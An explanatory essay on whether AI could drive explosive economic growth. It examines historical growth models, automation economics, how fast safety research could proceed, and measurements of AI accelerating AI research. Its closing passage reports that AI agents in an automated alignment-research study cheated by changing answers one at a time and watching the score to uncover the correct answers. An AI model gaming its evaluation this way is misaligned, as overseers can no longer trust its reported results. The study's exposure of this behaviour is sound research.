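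Real output can't become infinite, so Roodman treats his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops working at some point. New methods take time to spread, and production uses energy and natural resources that are in limited supply. When he added a resource that production uses up, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He concludes that the economy is less stable than it has looked over the last two centuries and could grow or shrink sharply.

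He also argues that acceleration is easier to explain than steady growth. Imagine an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four. People now have four times as much to invest, so in the next generation they add four units of each input, bringing each to six. Output rises to 36, which is ninefold growth, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

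Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this outcome by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. That assumption was reasonable for explaining a few decades of the 20th century, but it is much harder to defend over ten thousand years, during which people plainly used extra output to raise more children and try new methods.

### What the ancient figures can support

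Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), mainly because the data are poor. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

The most widely used source is an atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes their admission that they "pulled numbers out of the sky," though "not often."

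Other sources are not much of a check. Angus Maddison relied heavily on the same atlas for his figures before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). DeLong used Kremer's population series, which also drew on the atlas. Hanson, Kremer and Roodman were therefore fitting different curves to largely the same guesses.

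A single wrong population estimate could make a slowdown look like acceleration. In Kremer's estimates, the world's population doubled about every 1,850 years from 10,000 BC to year 1, and about every 1,130 years over the following 1,500 years. If 255 million people were alive in year 1 instead of Kremer's 170 million, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth would have slowed. An error of that size is quite possible, since Roodman cites an uncertainty of 75% in either direction for that date.

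Roodman tested whether such errors affect his results by raising all the output figures together and then lowering them, changing the oldest figures most. His estimate of b stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date moved by only a few years. This suggests that errors in a single direction have little effect on his results, but the test doesn't cover an error at a single date, which can create or hide an acceleration.

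Using population data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that b lies between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes both zero and positive values, so the early data are too imprecise to distinguish exponential growth (b = 0) from hyperbolic growth (b > 0). Roodman replied that Garfinkel had often tested whether b equals 1, as Kremer's theory implies, even though any value above zero eventually leads to infinity.

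Garfinkel leans towards treating the industrial revolution as one exceptional event, in which some barrier to growth disappeared. His reasons come from history more than statistics. The revolution began in Britain, although China had about 30 times as many people and was similarly advanced. If more people simply meant more ideas, it would more likely have begun in China. Barriers have also mattered in modern times. For much of its history, South Korea grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea, and their different institutions explain that far better than their population sizes do.

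Energy may have been another barrier. Before people used coal on a large scale, most energy came from plants, which people and animals ate or people burned, so the supply of fertile land limited production. Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who argues that trade raised English wages until it became profitable to invent labour-saving machines. England also had unusually cheap coal to run them. On this account, the timing depended on local conditions, and a different history could have delayed the Industrial Revolution for a long time.

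Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the discussion below Garfinkel's post. He agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show a trend, but pointed out that a model with several modes has more adjustable parameters and so should fit better even if it is wrong. The best data, he argued, come from after 1500, when growth rose over several centuries, and three exponentials fit that period badly. Garfinkel answered that a messy transition over several centuries need not follow a clean curve, and that the period is a poor guide to any general law because potatoes and maize from the Americas caused part of the early rise in population.

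Roodman's own tests support Garfinkel on the industrial revolution. When he fitted his model to the data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Output was surprisingly high again in 1870 and 1913, even after he added the earlier surprises to the data. Three such results in a row are hard to explain as chance. Roodman accepts that growth may come in episodes and that all of them may be over.

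Whether growth came in steps or accelerated continuously matters less for forecasts than one might expect. Garfinkel concludes that there is less reason to expect explosive growth than there would be if the hyperbolic pattern were well established. But he adds that someone who believes growth has jumped twice should still think a third jump more likely than not, before considering other evidence. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that both views allow for explosive growth this century, although he finds the case somewhat weaker if past growth came in steps.

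Garfinkel's estimate depends on counting the farming revolution as a jump comparable to the industrial revolution. Someone who regards the industrial revolution as unique has no series of jumps to extend. For them, whether growth takes off again depends on whether some new technology removes another barrier, and they cannot determine that from economic history alone.

### The slowdown since 1960

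*1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. The points form a nearly straight line that would reach zero in the early 21st century, but the trend broke in about 1960, after which doublings stopped getting shorter. If growth had continued to accelerate, the question of whether it came in steps or accelerated continuously might already be settled.

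Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Output has been below the median forecast of Roodman's model at every data point since 1990. Growth has also fallen short of his forecast from 2019 so far. By the simple formula, an economy whose output reaches infinity in 2047 would have completed about three quarters of a doubling in the first seven years, but growth of 3.2% a year produces less than a third of a doubling in that time.

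Kremer's mechanism suggests that growth stopped accelerating because people had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced many extra people to have ideas. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Output per person there has grown at a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, so the country nearest the technological frontier has gone about two centuries without the acceleration that hyperbolic growth implies.

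New ideas may also be getting harder to find. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the economic historian Anton Howes says that every innovation eventually spreads everywhere it is useful. Once every suitable farm has a tractor, tractors add no further growth. Rapid growth therefore requires frequent new innovations. If they become rarer, growth could slow permanently, a possibility that Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve both tend to obscure.

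Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, so the current one may be a pause of about a century. AI Impacts adds that slow population growth would matter less if machines could do people's work. Both points are reasonable and show that growth could speed up again, but neither is a reason to trust the date of 2047.

The slowdown is easier to reconcile with growth modes, since growth within a mode should be steady. Hanson's sum of four terms predicts a doubling time of 15 years, and the world economy took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. His preferred CES version does much worse. In that version, the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020, so the growth rate is the average of their two rates and the doubling time is about 12.5 years, falling toward 6.3. The actual doubling time has risen to about 22 years.

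Of these models, the plain sum of exponentials best describes the last 60 years, but its forecast for the next mode is vague, ranging from 18 days to four years.

### Ten doublings on four paths

Suppose a danger will arrive after ten more economic doublings, and the first takes 20 years. The calendar time left depends on how the doubling time changes after that.

If growth is steady at one doubling every 20 years, ten doublings take 200 years. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, they take 20 + 10 + 5 + ... years, or 39.96 years in total. If growth comes in modes, the first two doublings might take 20 years each before the economy starts to double every month, and the other eight would take eight months. The table also includes a path that uses Roodman's estimate of b.

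| Path | All ten doublings | Left after the second | Left after the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every doubling takes 20 years** | 200 years | 160 years | 100 years |
| **Each takes 68% as long as the last** | 62 years | 28 years | 8 years |
| **Each takes half as long as the last** | just under 40 years | just under 10 years | about 14 months |
| **Two take 20 years, then one a month** | 40 years 8 months | 8 months | 5 months |

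The fifth doubling is halfway to the danger on every path if progress is counted in doublings. By then, 50% of the calendar time has passed if growth is steady, 97% if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 99% if growth suddenly switches to a faster rate.

If a law took 7.3 years, as the AI Act did, legislators could begin after the fifth doubling and still finish in time on the first two paths, though with only about eight months to spare on Roodman's. On the halving path, they would have to begin by about year 32, early in the third doubling. By then the economy would be growing four times as fast as at the start, so they might suspect that time was short.

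On the path with a sudden switch, they would have to begin by about year 33. More than eight of the ten doublings would still be to come, and the economy would be growing at the same pace as in the previous three decades.

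## How fast the economy could double if AI does most work

We can't tell from economic history whether a new technology will remove another barrier to growth, but the supply of workers is an obvious candidate. A company can build a factory in a year or two, while a child takes about twenty years to become a worker. If AI and robots did most jobs, companies could manufacture workers too. Growth would then depend mainly on how quickly machines, factories and ideas could produce more of themselves.

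### When output can buy workers

A production function is an equation for how much an economy makes from its inputs. One of the simplest is

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and A is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how much output depends on labour, and economists often set it at about 0.7.

If labour and technology stay fixed, doubling capital raises output by only 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). The next doubling of capital costs twice as much and raises output by another 23%. Eventually all investment goes on replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops unless people invent something. If firms can buy labour too, they can double both inputs. Output then doubles, which pays for the next doubling, so growth can continue without new inventions.

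How fast it continues depends on what an AI worker costs. Two researchers at Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out the relationship. Suppose people invest a share s of output, and an AI system that does one person's work costs c dollars. Growth is fastest if firms spend a share α of that investment on AI workers and the rest on other capital. Ignoring wear and tear, the growth rate is then

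g = s × A × α^α × (1 − α)^(1−α) ÷ c^α

The economy's growth rate is proportional to the share of output that people invest. If the cost of an AI worker halves, the economy grows about 1.6 times as fast.

With US figures for the workforce and capital stock, growth exceeds 30% a year if c, the cost of the AI hardware needed to do one worker's job, is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output invested. Erdil and Besiroglu put c at about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, investing 20% of output is enough to reach 30% growth, and Western countries have saved that much in the past.

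The estimate of the brain's computation is very uncertain. If an AI system needs ten times as much computation as estimated, each AI worker costs $150,000. At that cost, the same formula gives growth of about 6% a year, and the economy would double in about 12 years instead of 2.6. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies and the effect of huge demand on chip prices. But chip prices were halving about every 2.5 years when Erdil and Besiroglu wrote, and better software could make AI workers even cheaper.

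Research strengthens the effect because AI workers can also look for new ideas. Suppose that doubling all the machines, including the AI workers, multiplies output by 2^β, and that doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^r. Output then more than doubles with each doubling of inputs if

β + r > 1

Growth becomes hyperbolic, and each doubling takes less time than the last. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 for the US economy, so twice the research eventually improves technology by about 25%. The condition holds for any β above 0.68, so it allows for ideas getting harder to find and some loss of efficiency as the economy expands.

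### How likely explosive growth is

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as gross world product rising by more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy doubles every 2.6 years. His main argument extends Kremer's account, in which growth stopped accelerating once extra output no longer led to more people who could come up with ideas. If AI could do both ordinary work and research, extra output would again lead to more ideas, because it would pay for more AI systems to produce them.

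Davidson adds that even models designed to explain steady modern growth usually predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough. He also thinks 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise, since growth has risen greatly before.

In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1%. Davidson gives this limited weight because the survey showed the experts growth figures for only the 20th century and did not mention advanced AI. The experts also rated their own expertise at six out of ten on average. He concludes that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible, and that explosive growth is far from certain. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 30% if people develop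 sufficiently advanced AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same 30% threshold but compare output with the highest level of any earlier year, so a rebound after a disaster doesn't count. They estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They warn against putting much confidence in that estimate because it relies on growth models in conditions far outside those in which economists have tested them.

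Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection that governments will block explosive growth, for example by limiting large training runs, requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals, or restricting the data that developers use. They think such rules are unlikely to prevent it, because many countries would have to enforce them for decades while AI became cheaper to train. They give the example of England, which once banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. From the 1780s smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints, and by the 1840s the government had given up. Regulation has restrained nuclear energy far more effectively, but they expect the economic and military rewards of AI to be much larger.

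Land, energy and raw materials are a different kind of limit, because AI workers can't just make more of them. Growth of 3.5% a year for a century would make the world economy about 30 times larger, or about five doublings. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris as saying the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce that much. Even slow growth would therefore require very different methods of production within five doublings. Faster growth would leave less time to develop them, though AI would presumably help.

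### Factories that build factories

A more direct way to estimate the speed limit is to ask how long an automated economy would take to build a copy of itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated this from US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as how much electricity, ore and machining go into aluminium. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, replaced the workers in each industry with robots and computers. He then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest growth possible if the economy reinvests everything it makes. He found that the economy would double about once a year with the production methods of 2017 and no new technology.

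Today's economy grows much more slowly partly because people consume about four fifths of what they produce. Most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there aren't enough workers to operate many more machines. Robots would remove that limit, and Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

His estimates vary with the assumptions, but all are far below the present doubling time of 22 years. The table draws on his article and on Parts 1 and 3 of his more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

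| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| **Production methods adapt to robots** | 4 to 8 months |
| **Methods of 2017, all output reinvested** | about 1 year |
| **Half of output reinvested** | 20 months |
| **Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels** | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| **Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories keep today's hours** | just over 2 years |

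These are speeds for an economy that already consists mostly of robots and heavy industry. The first doubling would take longer, because the automated sector would start from almost nothing. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models a sector that reinvests everything it makes and also receives a fixed share of the existing economy's output each year. If i is that share, v is the value of the capital needed per dollar of yearly output, and g is the sector's own growth rate, the time until total output has doubled is

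t = ln(1 + g × v ÷ i) ÷ g

Suppose the sector can double every year, v is 3, and investors put 5% of existing output into it. The first doubling of the whole economy then takes 5.4 years and the second about 1.6 years. Ten doublings take a little over 15 years. If investors put in 20% instead, the first doubling takes 3.5 years. A planner who watched only total output would see little change at first, then several doublings in quick succession.

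Supply chains could slow growth at first. Robot production now doubles about every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, and output can't rise far above that trend until companies build new factories. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, currently limits production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is 30 times current output but well short of the tens of millions of robots that Binder expects within a few years of AGI. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

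Readers of Binder's series raised similar doubts about advanced chips, which need some of the most complex factories. He replied that chips are a small part of the capital such an economy needs, so it could afford to build far more chip factories early on. One reader answered that money might not shorten the long lead times enough, and that a chip shortage might appear only after several doublings. Binder's tables might not show such a problem because they group chip factories with other electronics. He acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail.

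Carl Shulman thinks machines could eventually copy themselves even faster. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he points out that some complex living things reproduce within days, so a doubling every few months could be a conservative estimate for a machine economy. He also describes a physical limit on energy use. People use roughly 10^13 watts, and sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts, so ten doublings of energy use would bring it to about 5% of that sunlight. All this energy ends up as heat, so an economy that needed much more would have to move some industry into space or use energy more efficiently.

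### Why the slowest task may set the pace

An ordinary desktop computer now has about a hundred million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, a gain of almost 27 doublings. Over the same period, US income per person grew at its usual 2% a year, which amounts to only about one and a half doublings. The economist Charles Jones makes this comparison in an article that *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises. He attributes the gap to "weak links", the tasks that hold back production when everything else improves. For example, a builder with unlimited free architects won't finish many more houses without more bricklayers.

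Economists measure how easily one task can make up for another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output in one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, the remaining tasks keep the total finite. Suppose machines take over tasks that account for a share m of the economy's costs and perform them without limit, while everything else stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

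(1 ÷ (1 − m))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 for σ. At that value, unlimited free software would add less than 2% to output, because software is about 2% of the US economy. Tasks people do with their minds make up about a third of the economy, and performing all of them without limit would add less than 20% to output. Spread over ten years, that is less than two percentage points of extra growth a year.

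Erdil and Besiroglu use almost the same model but get far larger gains, mainly because they move all the workers and equipment that AI frees to the remaining tasks. This multiplies the gain by a further 1 ÷ (1 − m). Jones and Tonetti's simple calculation leaves the amount of work on those tasks unchanged.

| Share of the economy that AI takes over | σ | Gain if nobody changes task | Gain if all freed resources move |
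|---|---|---|---|
| **One third** | 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| **Nine tenths** | 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| **Nine tenths** | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The truth is probably between the last two columns. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, but over ten years many people would retrain or choose different jobs. Binder makes the same point about factories. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers.

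A one-time hundredfold gain would be large enough for explosive growth. It would average about 31% a year if spread over 17 years, but less than 10% if it took 50. Nobody knows what share of tasks will be hard to automate.

Jones and Tonetti also model how automation speeds up as machines help produce ideas. In one version, AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any speed-up. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Incomes in this version become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

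*Past Automation and Future A.I.* is a preliminary paper. For part of its evidence, the economists asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". Critics mostly disagree with the paper about how fast automation will happen. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post on the paper, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its writer expects automation to come much sooner.

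Shulman also attributes the weak effect of computers to the narrow range of tasks they could do. Computers became billions of times better at arithmetic, but the economy had only so much use for arithmetic while other work still depended on people. In the past, doubling compute raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI learns to do a wider range of work. If he is right, the past 50 years provide little evidence about what happens when machines can replace nearly every worker.

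The most direct argument against expecting slow growth is the model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), in which progress in one field can raise the productivity of research in others. For example, better AI software might help engineers design better chips, which help researchers write better software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

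In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, a point at which growth becomes infinite, so the economy in the model doubles an unlimited number of times before then. Real growth would hit some limit first, so the simulation is better evidence that growth could speed up sharply than of how large the speedup would be.

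They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model likewise produces explosive growth once machines take over the last weak links. The two papers differ mainly over how quickly the remaining tasks will be automated. A planner could learn more about that from watching which jobs AI still can't do than from general arguments about bottlenecks.

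However, weak links do not slow every danger. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking one link can break a chain. Someone with AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might do great damage by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory, long before AI could do most of the work needed to make people richer. Because bottlenecks make each economic doubling take longer, fewer doublings would then occur before the danger arrived.

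### Four per cent or a hundred

In September 2026, Moll and Imas argued that growth of 4% to 5% was a reasonable baseline, in response to several well-known people in AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AI could push annual growth to about 10% to 15%. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* said it could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. Moll and Imas read Sholto Douglas's advice about the 2030s, which Elon Musk endorsed, as a forecast that the economy would double every year.

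The table shows these forecasts and the main model results as doubling times. Jones and Tonetti's growth rates are for income per person, so total output would double somewhat sooner if the population grew.

| Forecast or model | Growth a year | One doubling | Three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jones and Tonetti, past pattern (2075)** | 2.5% | 28 years | 84 years |
| **Moll and Imas, baseline** | 4–5% | 14–18 years | 43–53 years |
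| **Jones and Tonetti, computer pattern (2040)** | 9.6% | 7.6 years | 23 years |
| **Amodei** | 10–15% | 5–7 years | 15–22 years |
| **Aschenbrenner, and the threshold for explosive growth** | 30% | 2.6 years | 8 years |
| **Douglas and Musk** | 100% | 1 year | 3 years |
| **Binder, with methods adapted to robots** | 180–700% | 4–8 months | 1–2 years |

Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Being twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, even though it sounds like a great deal. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. The exercise is a useful check on casual forecasts, but it can't show that such growth is impossible, because the sense that a hundredfold increase is absurd comes from experience of an economy in which people do the work.

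Moll and Imas accept this. They show that a standard textbook model produces explosive growth when capital replaces labour. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years requires five things to be true together:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that machines produce.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to make it.
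- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

If each of the five were 80% likely and independent of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time. They aren't independent, though, since AI good enough to automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. The fifth may not be necessary, because Binder's calculation and Erdil and Besiroglu's formula both produce explosive growth without new technology, as long as machines can do nearly all existing work. The speed of automation across the economy therefore matters most, and Moll and Imas make a strong case that it will take time. Hospitals, building firms and schools have to change how they work, and many jobs are messier than they look from inside an AI company.

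People have long disagreed about who would buy the output. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes the writer Martin Ford, who argues that workers are also customers, so an economy that automates their jobs must eventually decline. A reader of Binder's series asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied that companies and governments could buy the output instead, for example in an arms race. Their purchases could supply the demand, but growth driven by an arms race would be bleak.

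In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and an ally. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above 20%, so it doesn't show that MacAskill's side thinks such growth is likely. The winnings may also matter less in a world that has just become much richer.

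### Three doublings from now

Suppose a safety plan must be ready within three economic doublings. At 5% annual growth, the deadline is 43 years away, longer than most careers. At 30%, it is about eight years away, barely longer than the EU needs for its AI Act. If the economy doubles every year, it is three years away, and a government that started writing a similar law immediately would still be negotiating it at the deadline.

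Growth would not reach these rates at once. In the example of an automated sector that starts with 5% of existing output, the first three doublings take just over eight years, and the first alone takes almost two thirds of that time. Over 15 years, that economy doubles nearly ten times, while one growing at 4.5% a year doesn't quite double. A planner can't tell which to expect without first estimating how soon AI will do most work, and avoiding that estimate was much of the reason for setting the deadline in doublings.

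The planner also has to specify which economy is doubling. Moll and Imas discuss advanced economies, and their bet concerns the United States alone. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If its economy doubled while the rest of the world did not grow, gross world product would grow by only about a third of a doubling.

Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse as machines made more of them. Factories might then produce twice as many robots, drones and power plants each year while GDP grew much more slowly, and physical output could double three times before GDP doubled once. A deadline for preventing an automated arms race should probably be measured in doublings of physical output, since military power depends on how many weapons a country can build, whatever they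 cost.

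## Whether safety research would speed up with AI

A plan to be ready within three economic doublings works only if researchers can finish the safety work in that time, whether the doublings take 43 years or three years. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Robin Hanson expects people to find new ways of controlling software roughly as fast as they improve the software itself. If he is right, safety research needs about the same number of doublings at any pace of growth, and planners should set its deadline in doublings. But some research steps may take serial time, which extra workers can't shorten. Those steps would take as many years in a fast economy as in a slow one, so planners would have to start them by a calendar date.

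### How slow steps hold back fast ones

The formula used above for lawmaking, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to research. It is named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if many of its steps have to run in order. If a share h of a T-year research programme continues at its current speed and AI does the rest k times as fast, the programme takes T × (h + (1 − h) ÷ k) years.

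Suppose a safety programme would take ten years and AI does 80% of the work 20 times as fast. Eight of the years shrink to 0.4, the other two stay the same, and the programme takes 2.4 years. If AI sped up all of the work that much, the programme would take six months. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the two years of work it doesn't speed up, so the programme could be at most five times as fast.

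| Share of the ten-year programme that AI speeds up | AI works 20 times as fast | AI works 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 5.3 years | 5 years |
| **80%** | 2.4 years | 2 years |
| **95%** | just under a year | 6 months |
| **100%** | 6 months | 4 days |

The share of the work that AI can speed up matters more than how fast the AI is. If AI speeds up 80% of the work, increasing the speedup from 20 times to 1,000 times saves less than five months. Raising the share from 80% to 95% while keeping the speedup at 20 times saves 17 months.

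In this case, a deadline set in doublings would leave the programme too little time. At today's pace of growth, ten years is about 0.45 of an economic doubling. If the economy also sped up 20-fold, it would double every 1.1 years, and 0.45 of a doubling would pass in six months. The programme would need 2.4 years, or about 2.2 doublings.

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow and fast parts happen one after the other, but they can sometimes overlap. If the slow part is a two-year experiment that doesn't depend on the rest, the team could start it now. If AI became 20 times as fast two years later, the remaining fast part would take about five months.

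People can also move to the work that AI can't do, as Erdil and Besiroglu assume for the whole economy and Tadepalli for AI research. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, automating 80% of tasks allows at most 62 times as much research effort, even with unlimited AI labour. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all (σ = 0), the limit would be five times, as in Amdahl's law. The higher limit suits work in which a thousand cheap experiments can partly replace one brilliant idea, but not a trial that has to run for two years, because neither more staff nor other experiments will produce its result sooner.

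### Which steps might stay slow

Conceptual work often has to happen in order. Researchers can't prove that a training method keeps a model honest until someone has defined honesty precisely enough, and most extra researchers would have to wait for that definition. AI could still shorten the wait by thinking faster than people do. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the AI safety startup Resolution had agents translate a major theorem of geometry into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The agents produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution hopes to use the result to study how AI models generalise from their training. The agents followed a 112-page plan that stayed close to published mathematics, so this example shows how fast AI can work through a long chain of known steps. Finding the right definition may take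 longer, because nobody can predict how many attempts it will need.

Experiments take serial time when each depends on the result of the last. A larger computing cluster lets researchers run more experiments in each round, but not more rounds. They need fewer rounds if they choose experiments well, so some serial time shrinks as AI becomes more skilful. Other experiments take a fixed amount of time, such as a two-year study of whether officials who rely on an AI adviser become worse at noticing its mistakes.

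People also need time to check results and to learn whose results to trust. A regulator approving a powerful model must either understand the evidence herself or depend on someone who does. AI could do much of the checking, but she would then need a reason to trust that AI, and people usually come to trust a reviewer after seeing that reviewer be right in many cases.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

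*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments compared with human experts. Its eight research tasks covered subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model or person being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same AI coding agent ran every experiment, one at a time, on a single H100 chip, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

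The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much chip time to reach the same score. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

Because the experiments ran one after another, this is direct evidence that AI can cut serial time. AI reaches a given result much sooner than it did a year ago, but the scores that models reach with the full 40 hours have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of a speed-up. A safety programme that needs results as good as today's best would therefore gain more than one that needs results nobody has yet achieved.

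The tasks were also more clearly defined than most safety research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions, so the lack of new ideas may have more to do with the projects' 40-hour length than with AI.

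Evidence from inside one company is consistent with this. After examining internal records and interviewing staff, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included.

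The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

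Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what a speedup of 1.7 implies. A process that runs 1.7 times as fast takes 41% less time, so at least 41% of the work must be work that AI can already speed up. If the remaining 59% stayed at human speed, the overall speedup could never exceed 1.7. Forecasters who expect a much larger speedup are assuming that AI will soon take over much of that 59%.

New ideas are probably a large part of what remains. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The agents spent thousands of dollars on experiments and achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gains. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers human researchers went on to publish. The models often chose the same problems as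 the researchers, but much less often the same concrete approach. This fits Owen and Bye's result, though it doesn't prove that the models' approaches were worse, since researchers can overlook good ideas.

### AI that does alignment research

These measurements cover research on making AI more capable. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, has fewer clear measures of success, but AI has already done well where they exist.

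In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to teach it. The problem stands in for one people may face later, supervising AI more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

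When the team tried one of the agents' best methods in training Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways the team hadn't predicted. For instance, they changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers they were supposed to work out themselves.

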